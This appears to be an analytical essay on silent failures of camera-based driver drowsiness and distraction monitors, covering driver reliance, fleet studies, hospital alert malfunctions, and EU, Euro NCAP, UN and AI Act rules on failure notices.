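Official forecasts can be much more optimistic. The European Commission's *In-vehicle detection and warning devices* cites an eSafety Forum estimate for Germany. It assumes that 70% of passenger cars have monitoring systems, and the forecast is that these would affect half of all fatigue crashes and reduce such crashes by 35%. Since 70% of 50% is 35%, the estimate seems to assume that the systems avert every crash they affect and that nobody drives more because of them. With the values used above, monitors in 70% of cars would cut fatigue crashes by 14% if nobody relied on them.

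### Reliance and compliance

People can respond both to warnings and to their absence. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first response compliance and the second reliance. His example is a cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by not checking for ice while the warning is off.

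Only reliance makes an outage dangerous, for example when a driver feels tired but keeps going because he hasn't heard a chime.

Some reliance is reasonable, since silence from a working monitor is evidence that the driver is alert, but the evidence is weak and should reassure the driver only slightly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drivers on a motorway at three in the morning are drowsy, and their monitors warn 40% of the drowsy drivers and 1% of the others. The monitors stay silent for 180 drowsy drivers and 693 alert ones, so 21% of the drivers who get no warning are drowsy. If all the monitors had crashed, the figure would be 30%.

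Experiments on other kinds of decision aid suggest that people don't adjust their trust this finely. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below a reliability of about 0.75 they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. The paper cites Maltz and Shinar (2003) and Wickens and Dixon (2007) for this.

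That threshold is hard to apply to a driver monitor. Drivers are alert most of the time, so a monitor that never warned anyone would be correct well over 90% of the time, and reliability therefore can't simply mean the share of correct results. The paper also gives the threshold as 1.35 on an index from signal detection theory, which measures how well an aid separates events from non-events. An aid scores 1.35 if it catches 75% of events and raises a false alarm on 25% of non-events. Whether a monitor is above the threshold can depend on how many minutes of driving count as one decision, which is an arbitrary choice. A monitor at Euro NCAP's limits, with 40% detection and one false alert every two hours, scores about 2.1 if each decision covers one minute and about 1.1 if it covers ten.

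When an aid first fails after a long run of good results, the user has good reason to trust it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied two kinds of first failure, wrong advice and missing advice, and linked missing advice to complacency. Users can notice missing advice if the aid normally gives advice on every decision, but a driver can't see that a warning-only monitor has stalled.

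### Do drivers change their habits?

Drivers might get into the habit of using the chimes to stay awake and keep going when they should stop for a nap. Vincent, Noy and Laing had 32 people make two long overnight drives on a closed track, a week apart, stopping whenever they liked. Half of them had a working fatigue warning system on the second drive. The system made no difference to how tired they were, how long they drove, how often they stopped or how long they rested. The European Commission presents the study as confirming the worry about habits, but these results don't support that reading.

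The drivers generally ignored the warnings, so in terms of the model both $d$ and $e$ were close to zero. But the study was small. In a simple comparison of two groups of 16, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which would be a big change in driving time. One night with the device is also too short for a habit to form. The study does give another reason to doubt that $e$ is high, since the breaks, which averaged 30 minutes, reduced fatigue only slightly and briefly. A driver who heeds the chime and stops for half an hour at night may be nearly as sleepy when he sets off again.

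According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, a drowsiness warning is supposed to alert drivers to their state and motivate them to rest or do something else to become more alert. Motivating them seems to be harder than alerting them. In a driving-simulator experiment, notifications improved drowsy people's driving but didn't change when or how often they stopped to rest. That benefit lasts only as long as the notifications do, so if the monitor fails an hour later, the driver is still on the road and is sleepier than before.

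Another simulator experiment tested truck drivers who had just finished an overnight run. They drove for four more hours with an audible drowsiness alarm and a visual drowsiness indicator. They learned to anticipate the alarm, and when they expected it, they tried to wake themselves up until the indicator went down. Acting before the alarm sounded seems beneficial, but it also means the drivers were using the indicator to decide how hard to fight sleep. If the indicator froze at a low reading, they might stop trying too early. A drowsiness indicator therefore needs stricter protection against stale results than a chime does.

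Longer experience with a different kind of warning is more reassuring. Eighteen commercial drivers drove a truck with integrated crash warnings for ten months, and researchers observed no negative changes in their behaviour. But those warnings concern hazards on the road, so a driver can't easily use them to decide whether he is fit to keep driving.

### The Australian truck fleet

An Australian freight company collected far more data. From 2011 it fitted its trucks with driver monitors made by Seeing Machines, each with an infrared camera on the dashboard. The data cover 342 trucks, which travelled 79.8 million kilometres in about 1.1 million hours. In the first stage, the monitors only recorded. In the second, they also warned the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the third, the manufacturer's staff also alerted the company, whose dispatchers could talk to the driver and suggest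 a break or send a replacement.

The researchers counted fatigue events in which the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds. The manufacturer's staff confirmed each one from a three-second video.

| Stage | Trips with an event | Events per 1,000 hours | Adjusted change from first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 3.74% | 56 | |
| Warning the driver | 1.3% | 17.9 | −66% |
| Warning the driver and the company | 0.18% | 1.3 | −94% |

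The 66% reduction does not measure $e$. The monitor sounds its alarm only after the driver's eyes have closed, so the alarm can't prevent the event that triggers it. It could prevent a second event on the same trip by waking the driver, but the share of trips with any event at all also fell by about 65%. Some alarms that staff later judged false may have roused a driver before the first confirmed event. Otherwise, the drivers must have been less sleepy to begin with or worked harder to stay awake. If the warnings caused that change, $d$ was negative in this fleet, meaning drivers with monitors did less drowsy driving.

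It isn't certain that the warnings caused the fall in events. There was no control group, and the researchers didn't know who was driving on any trip. The company added trucks during the project, so the later stages included different vehicles and routes. The change in vehicles is an unlikely explanation, because events fell by 69% and then by 97% in the 16 trucks that were used in all three stages. However, different people may have driven those trucks. The company already had a strong safety programme and may have changed how it managed its drivers in other ways. Seeing Machines paid for the research, employed one of the researchers from 2014, and had its own staff decide what counted as an event.

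Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, found a 93% reduction in a smaller project with the same technology, covering 49 trucks from three South African companies over five months. The 93% that Seeing Machines advertises probably comes from this project. Deans and colleagues note that the manufacturer doesn't explain that figure, and they found no independent data on the performance of any aftermarket system.

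A randomised trial summarised by the NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, avoids some of these problems. Fleet drivers used a fatigue detector either with or without alarms. With Optalert, one of the two products in the trial, the alarms cut critical drowsiness events by more than half. That is similar to the reduction at the freight company when only the driver was warned, which makes it more plausible that the warnings caused much of that reduction.

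Private motorists may respond differently, because nobody phones them after a microsleep and they can't ask a dispatcher to send another driver. Truck drivers may also try harder to avoid an alarm if they think their employer will hear about it. But an employer can also make drivers rely on a monitor when they haven't chosen to. Deans and colleagues suggest that if wearable sensors such as wristbands prove accurate, regulators could consider changing the limits on driving hours based on the driver's measured state. If the sensor then failed in the eleventh hour of a shift that was legal only because of it, the driver would not be in the same position as one without a sensor, who would already have had to stop under the old limits.

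None of the stages in the Australian project shows what happens when warnings stop, because the company never went back to recording without warnings. If the drivers had learned better habits, an outage might have done little harm. If they were only avoiding the alarm, their old habits might have returned within days. And if they had begun to take silence as a sign that they were safe, they could have ended up worse off than at the start.

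A fleet could test this. Some trucks would have monitors that only record. Others would have working warnings for six months, and then the warnings would stop, with notice to the drivers in only half of these trucks. All the monitors would record throughout. Researchers would need about 1,650 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in events. At the Australian fleet's original rate, that would take around 30,000 driving hours per group, or more because the same drivers tend to have several events. The whole experiment would need less than a tenth of the hours that fleet recorded.

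Deans and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to ask people to drive tired on public roads. This experiment wouldn't do that, but an unannounced outage could still endanger a driver who relied on the warnings. The drivers would have to agree beforehand to outages at unknown times, which would make them rely on the monitor less, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the harm of losing the warnings.

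### Noticing one's own sleepiness

A warning-only monitor leaves the driver to do all the steering and braking, so those skills should not fade. But he may get worse at noticing that he is sleepy and deciding to stop. People aren't very good at this even without a monitor. In a survey of 593 long-haul truck drivers, nearly half said they had fallen asleep at the wheel at some point, and a quarter had done so in the past year.

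A monitor could improve or weaken a driver's ability to notice his own sleepiness. A driver who hears a chime as his eyelids get heavy may learn to recognise the feeling, as the truck drivers who anticipated their alarm in the simulator seem to have done. But a driver who waits for the chime before asking himself whether he is tired gets less practice. The timing of the warning probably matters, because a driver who is usually warned before he notices he is sleepy can leave the judging to the monitor, while a later warning confirms a judgement he has already made.

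If the skill does fade, a failure notice won't immediately return the driver to the baseline. He may want to return to his old habits and still miss signs he would have noticed two years earlier. The model could represent this by replacing the 1.00 for an announced outage with a slightly higher number, but the studies above don't provide one.

### Hospital alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

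Hospitals provide detailed evidence on the third premise. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that affected software for reminding doctors to order tests or drugs. Like a drowsiness monitor, the software only advises, and it stays silent when it has nothing to suggest.

| Reminder | Fault | Effect on reminders | Duration |
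|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule | About 9,800 too few | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that always came out false | About 177,000 too few | 850 days |
| Many different reminders | A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | About 859,000 too many | A few days |
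| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | An outside service stopped recognising the drugs that patients already took | About 70,000 too many | 19 days |

Users reported both floods of extra reminders almost at once. After the upgrade, for example, the software suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. But the missing reminders went unrecognised for more than a year. A researcher found the amiodarone fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder didn't appear during an attempted demonstration. The team then graphed how often each of the 201 active reminders had fired over the years and found the gap in the lead reminders.

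The amiodarone fault was particularly hard to notice because it was partial. During the fault, the software still produced about 71% of the expected number of reminders. Patients who had started the drug before the change kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Anyone who tested the reminder might have picked one of these patients and concluded that it worked. A driver monitor that fails only for people in certain sunglasses would pass the same kind of check if the tester wasn't wearing them.

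Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computer systems. Twenty-seven had seen at least one such malfunction, and 24 said they had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the survey probably undercounts missing alerts, because hospitals that depend on users' reports mostly hear about the faults that users notice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases at various healthcare organisations, again including alerts that failed to appear.

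These cases show that professionals can lose a warning for years without knowing it, but not that anyone was harmed. One patient's record could trigger the same reminder many times, so there were far fewer affected patients than missing reminders. Some doctors will have ordered the tests anyway, especially the lead tests, which Massachusetts law requires. To find out whether doctors relied on the reminders, researchers would have to compare how many tests doctors ordered during the fault with how many they ordered before the hospital had reminders.

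A driver is even less likely to notice missing warnings than a hospital is. The Boston hospital was missing about 208 lead reminders a day. If a driver normally hears one alert every 50 hours and alerts come at random, a working monitor still has a 5% chance of staying silent for 150 hours, which is six months for someone who drives 300 hours a year. With a worse monitor that gives a false alert every two hours, the chance of silence falls to 5% after only six hours. Reducing false alarms therefore makes a silent failure harder to detect, so a failure notice is more important on a good monitor than on a bad one.

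The carmaker can notice missing warnings much sooner if it counts alerts across many cars. Wright and colleagues estimated the expected number of reminders for each day from the long-term trend and whether it was a weekend, and the same method would work for cars. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and give one alert in 50 hours, the carmaker should see about 200 alerts a day, so a software update that silenced them all would be obvious the next morning. The total wouldn't reveal a fault in only a few cars, but the carmaker could look for one by grouping the counts by camera version or software release. It would first need permission to collect the data.

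### Overall benefit and harm during an outage

Defenders of silence as a default can accept that some drivers rely on their monitors and still argue that the warnings do more good than harm overall. The model supports this argument if reliance is modest. With 10% more drowsy driving and a monitor that fails unannounced for a tenth of the time, average risk is still about 10% below the baseline. The truck data suggest that the benefit could be larger. On that evidence, occasional failures don't justify leaving monitors out of cars.

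But this reply compares having a monitor with not having one, while the choice of a default is about what should happen once the monitor has failed. In the same example, the driver's risk during an unannounced outage is 10% above the baseline, and the monitor's benefit at other times and to other drivers doesn't reduce it. A failure notice could bring his risk back to the baseline without reducing the benefit of the warnings, so that benefit, though a good reason to fit the monitor, doesn't justify leaving out the notice.

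The driver may see the notice and only partly change his behaviour. If he goes halfway back to his old habits, his risk is 5% above the baseline. The notice may also come too late. Suppose he set off at midnight after a full day's work because he trusted the monitor to wake him. If the notice appears at two in the morning, he can still stop, but he may be an hour from home, and in a car with no monitor he might have stayed in a hotel. A notice before he sets off is therefore more useful than one on the motorway. If the monitor failed during the previous journey and hasn't recovered, the car should show the notice as soon as he gets in.

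### The cost of false alarms

Engineers could try to make up for outages and missed episodes by making the monitor more sensitive, but this usually produces more false alarms. A driver who hears too many may stop acting on warnings, which lowers $e$, or switch the monitor off, which lowers $a$.

Switching the monitor off is less dangerous than leaving it on and ignoring the chimes, because the driver then knows that no warning will come. A driver who ignores the chimes gets no benefit from them, and if he still finds the silence reassuring, his risk is the same as in an unannounced outage.

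Suppose that a more sensitive setting raises detection from 40% to 60%, but the extra false alarms lead 40% of drivers to switch the monitor off. The share of all drowsy episodes that it detects falls from 40% to 36%, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The change is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of drivers keep the monitor on. To work this out, a carmaker needs to know how many customers switch the warnings off, as well as how the detector performs in tests.

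Euro NCAP's recommended limits for 2026, as Deans and colleagues list them, allow more false alarms for mild conditions than for serious ones. The last column shows how many false alarms a monitor at each limit would give in a year to someone who drives 300 hours.

| Condition | Minimum share detected | Most false alerts allowed | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 40% | One in 2 hours | 150 |
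| Long distraction | 80% | One in 20 hours | 15 |
| Microsleep | 40% | One in 100 hours | 3 |
| Sleep | 40% | One in 200 hours | 1.5 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | One in 1,000 hours | 0.3 |

A driver who got 150 false drowsiness alerts a year would probably stop paying attention to them. If microsleep alerts used the same sound, he might ignore those too, although they are much more likely to be real. Using a different sound for each would help drivers keep heeding the rarer microsleep alerts. Most monitors presumably give fewer false drowsiness alerts than the limit allows, since few carmakers would want to sell a car that gave one every two hours. The EU rules encourage manufacturers to reduce false alerts but set no numerical limit.

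A warning system can work despite false alarms. In the Australian trucks, drivers heard an alarm for every event the monitor detected, including those that staff soon afterwards classified as false, yet fatigue events fell by two-thirds. Those drivers worked for a company that took fatigue seriously, and an employee may feel less free than a private motorist to switch a monitor off. Some of the false alarms may also have seemed fair to the drivers, such as any that sounded when a driver was awake but looking down at his phone instead of the road.

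People may ignore a warning even when they trust it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the reminders about blood-pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Most often they said that they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These sensible reasons for delay suggest that the doctors had read and understood the advice. A driver may also have a good reason to ignore a drowsiness chime for a few minutes, such as when the next safe place to stop is ten kilometres away. But he is less able than the doctors to decide that the warning is wrong, because sleepiness affects his judgement.

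## What do the rules require when a warning system fails?

EU law covers drowsiness warnings and distraction warnings in separate regulations. When either system fails, the regulations require at most that the car show the driver a failure notice. Neither requires the car to slow down, limit its speed or refuse to start. Both therefore allow a failed system to stop giving warnings by default, and they differ mainly in which failures the car must report to the driver.

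### Failure notices for drowsiness warnings

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* sets the requirements for the DDAW. It took effect for new vehicle types in July 2022, two years before the warning became compulsory in every new vehicle. It exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 70 km/h. The driver may silence the warnings but can't switch off the system, and the warnings normally come back the next time the car starts.

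If the car detects a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must show a constant visual warning, such as a symbol or a message. Because this warning depends on detecting the failure, the regulation also requires self-checks with no "appreciable time interval" between them. If a failure is "electrically detectable", the warning must appear without delay.

The regulation defines neither phrase and doesn't list what a self-check has to examine. An unplugged camera is electrically detectable on any reading, because its signal disappears. A hung neural network may not be, because the wiring and voltages stay the same. A watchdog can detect the hang, and although it's arguable whether that counts as electrical detection, the car has to signal the failure once it's detected, whatever the method.

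It is less clear whether the car has to detect a hung model. A self-check that confirms the camera has power and the network connection works could run ten times a second without detecting that the results have stopped. A heartbeat signal from the end of the pipeline would catch this, but the regulation doesn't require one.

A monitor that waits three seconds before showing a notice, so that the symbol doesn't flicker, is probably acceptable for a stalled model, because a two-second gap hardly affects a system that looks for sleepiness building up over minutes. The same delay would be hard to defend for a disconnected camera.

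The car must also announce non-electrical failures that it detects, such as a covered sensor. Temporary obstructions such as sun glare are exempt.

Some failures appear only while the car is moving, because the system need not switch on until the car exceeds 70 km/h and a fault may lie in a program that runs only then. The regulation therefore requires the car to store a record of such failures and show the notice from every start, for as long as the "failure or defect persists".

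That works well for a broken camera but less well for a software crash, which restarting usually clears. Suppose a memory leak crashes the monitor after 90 minutes of driving. The monitor runs again the next morning, but the defect is still in the program and will crash it after another 90 minutes. Read literally, the rule would keep the notice on until someone installs corrected software. A carmaker could reply that a monitor that is working hasn't failed. The literal reading is better for a driver on a long journey, but on short trips he would see the notice even though the monitor works the whole way.

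### The 40% minimum

Whether a stall counts as a failure also depends on what the system has to achieve. To get a drowsiness warning approved, the carmaker tests it on at least ten people, who typically rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. Each person's sensitivity is the share of their drowsy episodes in which the system warned. The system passes if it meets either of two criteria:

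- The average sensitivity is above 40%.
- The lower bound of a 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%. The regulation explains this as 95% of participants having a sensitivity of more than 20%.

For tests on an open road, the thresholds fall to 35% and 17.5%. If the sleepiness measurements are more than 15 minutes apart, the thresholds rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points, so a simulator test with such intervals needs 45% or 22.5%.

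The regulation assumes that sensitivities follow a normal distribution. On its own explanation, the second criterion then comes to roughly

$$\bar{s} - 1.645\,\sigma > 20\%$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average sensitivity and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between participants. These three invented monitors were each tested on ten people in a simulator:

| Monitor | Average | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Result |
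|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 82% of episodes in five people and none in the other five | 41% | 43 points | Below zero | Passes on the average |
| Works about equally badly for everyone | 35% | 8 points | 22% | Passes on the lower bound |
| Somewhat better on average, but less even | 38% | 15 points | 13% | Fails |

A monitor that never warns half of all drivers can therefore get approval. The Commission writes in a recital that it prefers the second criterion, which shows whether the system works equally well for all drivers, but it lets carmakers use either.

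Chance also strongly affects the result of such a small test. If each of ten participants has one drowsy episode, the system must detect at least five of them in a simulator or four on the road. A system with a true detection rate of only 30% would pass about 15% of the simulator tests and 35% of the road tests.

The minimum takes no account of false alarms. A monitor that chimed every five minutes regardless of the driver's state would score 100%, although it would break the general duty to minimise errors. Outages don't count either, because the test measures a working system. The calculation also leaves out a learning phase of up to 30 minutes. In terms of the risk model for reliance and outages, the regulation sets a minimum for $s$, the share of episodes detected, but not for $a$, the share of driving time in which the monitor works.

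### When the camera is an optional extra

The drowsiness regulation requires the system to analyse how the car is being driven, for example from steering or lane position. Measurements of the driver's body, such as eyelid closure, are optional additions. A carmaker can therefore comply using steering data alone, and many drowsiness warning systems have no camera that could stall.

Suppose a car uses both methods, and its steering analysis detects 42% of drowsy episodes alone and 70% with the camera's help. If the camera software crashes, the driver loses two-fifths of the warnings, but the system is still above the 40% minimum, so the wording of the regulation doesn't require the car to show a notice. An approval authority might object that without a working camera, this is no longer the system it approved. The separate provision on covered sensors seems to apply whatever the remaining sensitivity,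 so the car may have to show a notice if a sticker covers the lens, even though it doesn't have to when the camera software crashes.

A carmaker that wants drivers to know what protection they have would tell them anyway when the camera stops working. The system could keep analyzing steering, with a message that detection is limited.

If the monitor crashes and restarts, it should reload the driver's earlier calibration only if the same person is still driving. The regulation complicates this check because it requires the system to work without biometric information, including facial recognition. The monitor could instead check that the driver's door has stayed shut and the seat belt has stayed fastened since the crash.

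### Distraction warnings

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* covers advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems, which must track the driver's gaze and so in practice need a camera. Carmakers could seek approval under it from January 2024. The systems became compulsory for new vehicle types on 7 July 2024 and for all newly registered cars, vans, lorries and buses on 7 July 2026.

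In the annexes, the European Commission distinguishes permanent failures from temporary ones. When the car detects a permanent failure, it must show a constant visual warning, and it must store failures between journeys, much as the drowsiness rule requires. But the ADDW has to complete only one self-check, before it starts operating, which can't catch a model that hangs an hour later. After that check, the car must warn of electrically detectable failures, but the rules don't specify how often it must check for them.

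The minimum for a blocked camera is also low. The system must recognise a lasting obstruction at least when the sensor measures no light. A greasy film or a thin sticker lets some light through, so a carmaker can meet this minimum without detecting either.

A dashboard notice is optional for a temporary, non-electrical failure, such as when the camera can't see enough of the driver's face. The carmaker must still tell drivers about the limitation, but it may do so in writing, and a paragraph in the owner's manual would apparently be enough. A driver whose sunglasses stop the camera from working may then get no sign of the failure on the road. Of the silent failures, this is the most likely to harm someone who relies on the warnings.

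During a failure, the system must stay on but may stop giving distraction warnings. This is sensible when bad data would otherwise cause repeated false warnings. But because the failure notice is optional, the warnings can stop for a while without any indication that they have stopped.

The regulation doesn't specify how long a failure must last to be permanent. If a processor overheats on hot afternoons and stalls for 20 minutes, the software can't determine at the start whether the processor will recover, so the carmaker has to choose a time limit. A loose connector that cuts out for 20 seconds is harder to classify. The option to stay silent doesn't cover this failure because it is electrical. But the duty to announce electrically detectable failures appears under the heading "Permanent failures". The safer reading is that the system must show the notice.

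A short stall can also make a warning late. At 50 km/h or more, the system must normally warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. This limit can rise by 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations that the manufacturer declares, which may include problems with the vehicle. If an authority accepted brief processor overloads as such a situation, the limit would become 5 seconds. In the earlier example of a two-second jam, software that counted the gap as looking down would meet this limit by warning after 4.5 seconds, but software that paused its timer would miss it by warning after 5.5 seconds.

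The law published in November 2023 still has these gaps. The Spanish edition, the European Commission's *Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2023/2590 de la Comisión* (2023), has the same wording on permanent failures and the single initial self-check as the annexes adopted that July. In a recital, the Commission undertakes to develop further requirements by July 2027 on subjects that include repeated short glances and non-visual distraction, but the recital doesn't mention failure notices.

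### Which stalls require a notice

The table applies both regulations to faults in a camera-based monitor. It assumes that the drowsiness warning can't meet its minimum without the camera.

| Fault | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| The camera cable breaks | Notice without delay | Notice |
| The program crashes and doesn't restart | Notice once the car detects it | Notice once the car detects it |
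| The model hangs and its last result stays in force | Notice if detected, but the self-check may not cover it | Notice if detected and permanent, but only the initial check is compulsory |
| The processor jams for two seconds | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| The processor overheats, stalls for 20 minutes and recovers | Notice during the stall | Open, because "permanent" has no time limit |
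| The program crashes on every long journey, and restarting clears it | Open whether the notice must return at the next start | Open for the same reason |
| Dark glasses hide the eyes | Open, because only "temporary" obstructions are exempt | Notice optional, and written information is enough |

A carmaker that doesn't fit a watchdog could argue that it has complied in the third case, since its car never detected a failure. An authority could answer that a self-check is inadequate if it can't detect that the monitor has stopped working. The drowsiness regulation supports that answer better than the distraction regulation does, because the drowsiness regulation requires checks throughout the journey.

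### Approval tests and inspections

Neither regulation describes an approval test in which someone unplugs the camera or crashes the software. A technical service, the laboratory that tests vehicles for the approval authority, must establish that the system meets the technical requirements, including those on failure notices, but the prescribed tests concern the warnings. For drowsiness, the manufacturer proposes a test that should trigger the warning, and the laboratory may repeat it twice if no warning comes.

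To test distraction warnings, a driver looks at up to 14 types of location in the car, such as his lap or the gear lever, at two driving speeds. He has no beard, glasses, hat or mask unless the carmaker agrees otherwise. If the system doesn't warn him when he looks at one of these locations, he repeats that test up to twice, and the system fails only if it gives no warning in either repeat.

These repeats allow for human error, since a test driver may not hold his gaze steadily, but they can also let an unreliable monitor pass. Suppose brief stalls make a monitor miss 10% of long glances at random. It fails at a given place and speed only if it misses three times in a row, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Over 28 combinations of place and speed, its chance of failing the whole test is about 3%. A monitor that missed 30% of glances would still pass nearly half the time.

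Periodic roadworthiness tests check the failure notice more directly. The inspector switches on the car, confirms that the lamp or the shared area of the screen works, and then looks at the failure symbol. This catches a fault that the car has detected and stored, but not a temporary stall that leaves no notice. If the car supports it, the inspector can also check the system's function and software integrity through an electronic interface.

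An owner could try to pass inspection by disabling the warning symbol. The manufacturer must therefore explain to the authority, in confidence, how the car resists simple tampering with the symbol, unless inspectors have a second way of checking the system. A negotiating mandate from the Council of the European Union (2026) would add driver-assistance and other safety systems to the items that inspectors check at the roadside.

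The same rules may soon apply more widely. In March 2026, a UN forum adopted Regulation 182 on drowsiness warnings and Regulation 183 on distraction warnings, each by 35 votes to none. Both are based on EU regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), respectively. A June document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into force. The regulations will bind the EU, according to a Council decision on EUR-Lex. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group behind them has asked to continue until October 2028 to write the next version, which could define a permanent failure or specify what a self-check must cover.

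### Degraded and non-functional monitors at Euro NCAP

Carmakers don't have to satisfy Euro NCAP to sell a car, but its rules are more exact about timing. The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls a camera-based monitor "degraded" when one subsystem becomes fully unavailable and "non-functional" when the entire system does. For example, a monitor is degraded if eye tracking fails but head tracking continues. It then can't detect a driver who looks down without moving their head.

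When certain obstructions leave the monitor non-functional or inactive, the car must inform the driver within ten seconds. The list of obstructions is much the same as in 2023, except that a monitor must now keep working when the driver has a face mask or a long beard. The car may limit an audible notice to once per journey, but a visual notice must stay on or reappear at intervals, provisionally every ten minutes.

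The protocol does not require this notice when a monitor is only degraded. A driver in very dark glasses may lose every function that depends on his eyelids, but if the software can still follow his head, the system does not count as non-functional and the car need not tell him. Some suppliers' systems fall back on head position, which can both hide the loss and remove the duty to inform the driver. A crash in the eye-tracking program alone would have the same effect.

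A crash of the whole monitor fits the definition of non-functional, but the protocol starts the ten-second period when an obstruction appears, so it gives no starting point for a crash when nothing is blocking the camera. Ten seconds is also long compared with the three seconds of eye closure after which the protocol treats a driver as asleep.

The laboratory test follows the same pattern. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver blocks a camera in the instrument cluster by gripping the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds. If the camera is elsewhere, the laboratory skips this test unless the manufacturer has declared that some other obstruction stops the monitor from working. The procedure doesn't include a test in which the software stalls. If the car reports a fault while the laboratory is preparing the driver-monitoring tests, the laboratory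 makes adjustments and tries again, so a monitor that sometimes fails to start doesn't necessarily lose points.

### The AI Act's "safety component"

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. For AI built into a product such as a car, the classification depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component". Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the definition of that term. A component can qualify if it is intended to perform a safety function or if its malfunction would endanger people or property.

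A drowsiness monitor probably qualifies because of its purpose. Carmakers fit it to prevent crashes, and EU law requires it for that reason. Meeting one part of the test is enough, so it doesn't matter that the monitor only sounds a chime, or that the steering and brakes still work normally when the monitor fails.

Whether a warning system also qualifies because of what happens when it fails depends on whether drivers are expected to rely on it. The ISO 26262 rating of a missing warning depends on the same thing.

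The failure test matters more for components with no safety purpose. Software that chooses music to suit the driver's taste, for example, might qualify under this test if a bug in it could reset the controller that drives the wheels, as faulty communication with the telematics module could in the Jeep Wrangler 4xe.

The 2026 amendment also added Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) to the rules on which AI systems are high-risk, but a high-risk classification has little direct effect on a monitor in a type-approved car. The Act leaves such vehicles largely to vehicle law, so its duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy don't apply directly to the carmaker. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. The drowsiness and distraction regulations therefore still determine when a stalled monitor needs a failure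 notice.

The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Those for uses that the Act lists separately, including some monitoring of workers, apply from 2 December 2027. A freight company whose dispatchers follow up drivers' drowsiness alerts could fall under the earlier date because of how it uses the alerts, even if the owner of a private car with the same camera has no duties.

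## What changes when the monitor's output permits or triggers vehicle action?

EU law lets a warning system stop issuing warnings when it fails, since the driver is still steering. If the car is steering itself, shutting off after a failure can kill someone. Suppose a car with steering and speed assistance is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway when the driver falls asleep, and then the camera monitoring him freezes. If that failure switches off the assistance, nobody is steering. At that speed, a car angled one degree from its lane drifts sideways at 0.63 metres a second, so with 0.9 metres of room on each side, it crosses the line in about a second and a half.

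When the monitor has failed, the software can't check whether the driver is asleep or awake, so its response must be acceptable in either case.

| Response to the failure | If the driver is awake | If the driver is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Keep steering and show nothing | He doesn't know that nothing is checking his attention | The car drives on with nobody watching the road |
| Stop steering at once | He has to take over without notice | The car leaves its lane within seconds |
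| Brake to a stop at once | The car stops in traffic for no reason | The car stops, and others may hit it from behind |
| Keep steering, ask him to take over, and stop if he doesn't | He takes over | He wakes up, or the car stops |

Only the last response is tolerable in both cases, and it is the hardest to engineer. The steering, the brakes and the camera that tracks the lane markings must keep working for perhaps half a minute after the driver monitor fails. The car also needs a way to detect the driver's answer without the monitor's failed camera, such as a sensor for hands on the wheel.

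Even drivers who are awake can miss a handover. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes a trial that Ford ran before launching BlueCruise, using General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison. When Super Cruise disengaged, 80% of the participants missed critical warning cues, and a quarter of them assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared.

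### UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. It entered into force in September 2024. The assistance may become active only if the system can monitor the driver for disengagement, the driver is wearing a seat belt, and the system has detected no failure that affects safety.

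If a car's camera is not working at the start of a journey, the car must therefore keep the assistance off and give the reason if the driver tries to switch it on. This is a good default because the driver is already steering and loses only some convenience.

A failure is harder to handle when it happens mid-journey. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the car detects that it temporarily can't determine where the driver is looking, it may keep steering within its lane but must not leave it. The paragraph containing this rule doesn't define how long "temporarily" may last.

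This rule only helps if the car detects the loss. Another paragraph allows a manoeuvre such as a lane change to begin only if the driver "is not detected to be disengaged". A hung monitor also meets that condition, because it detects no disengagement. If the last result before the hang was "eyes on the road" and the software never lets results expire, the car could change lanes with a sleeping driver without its software detecting a breach of either rule.

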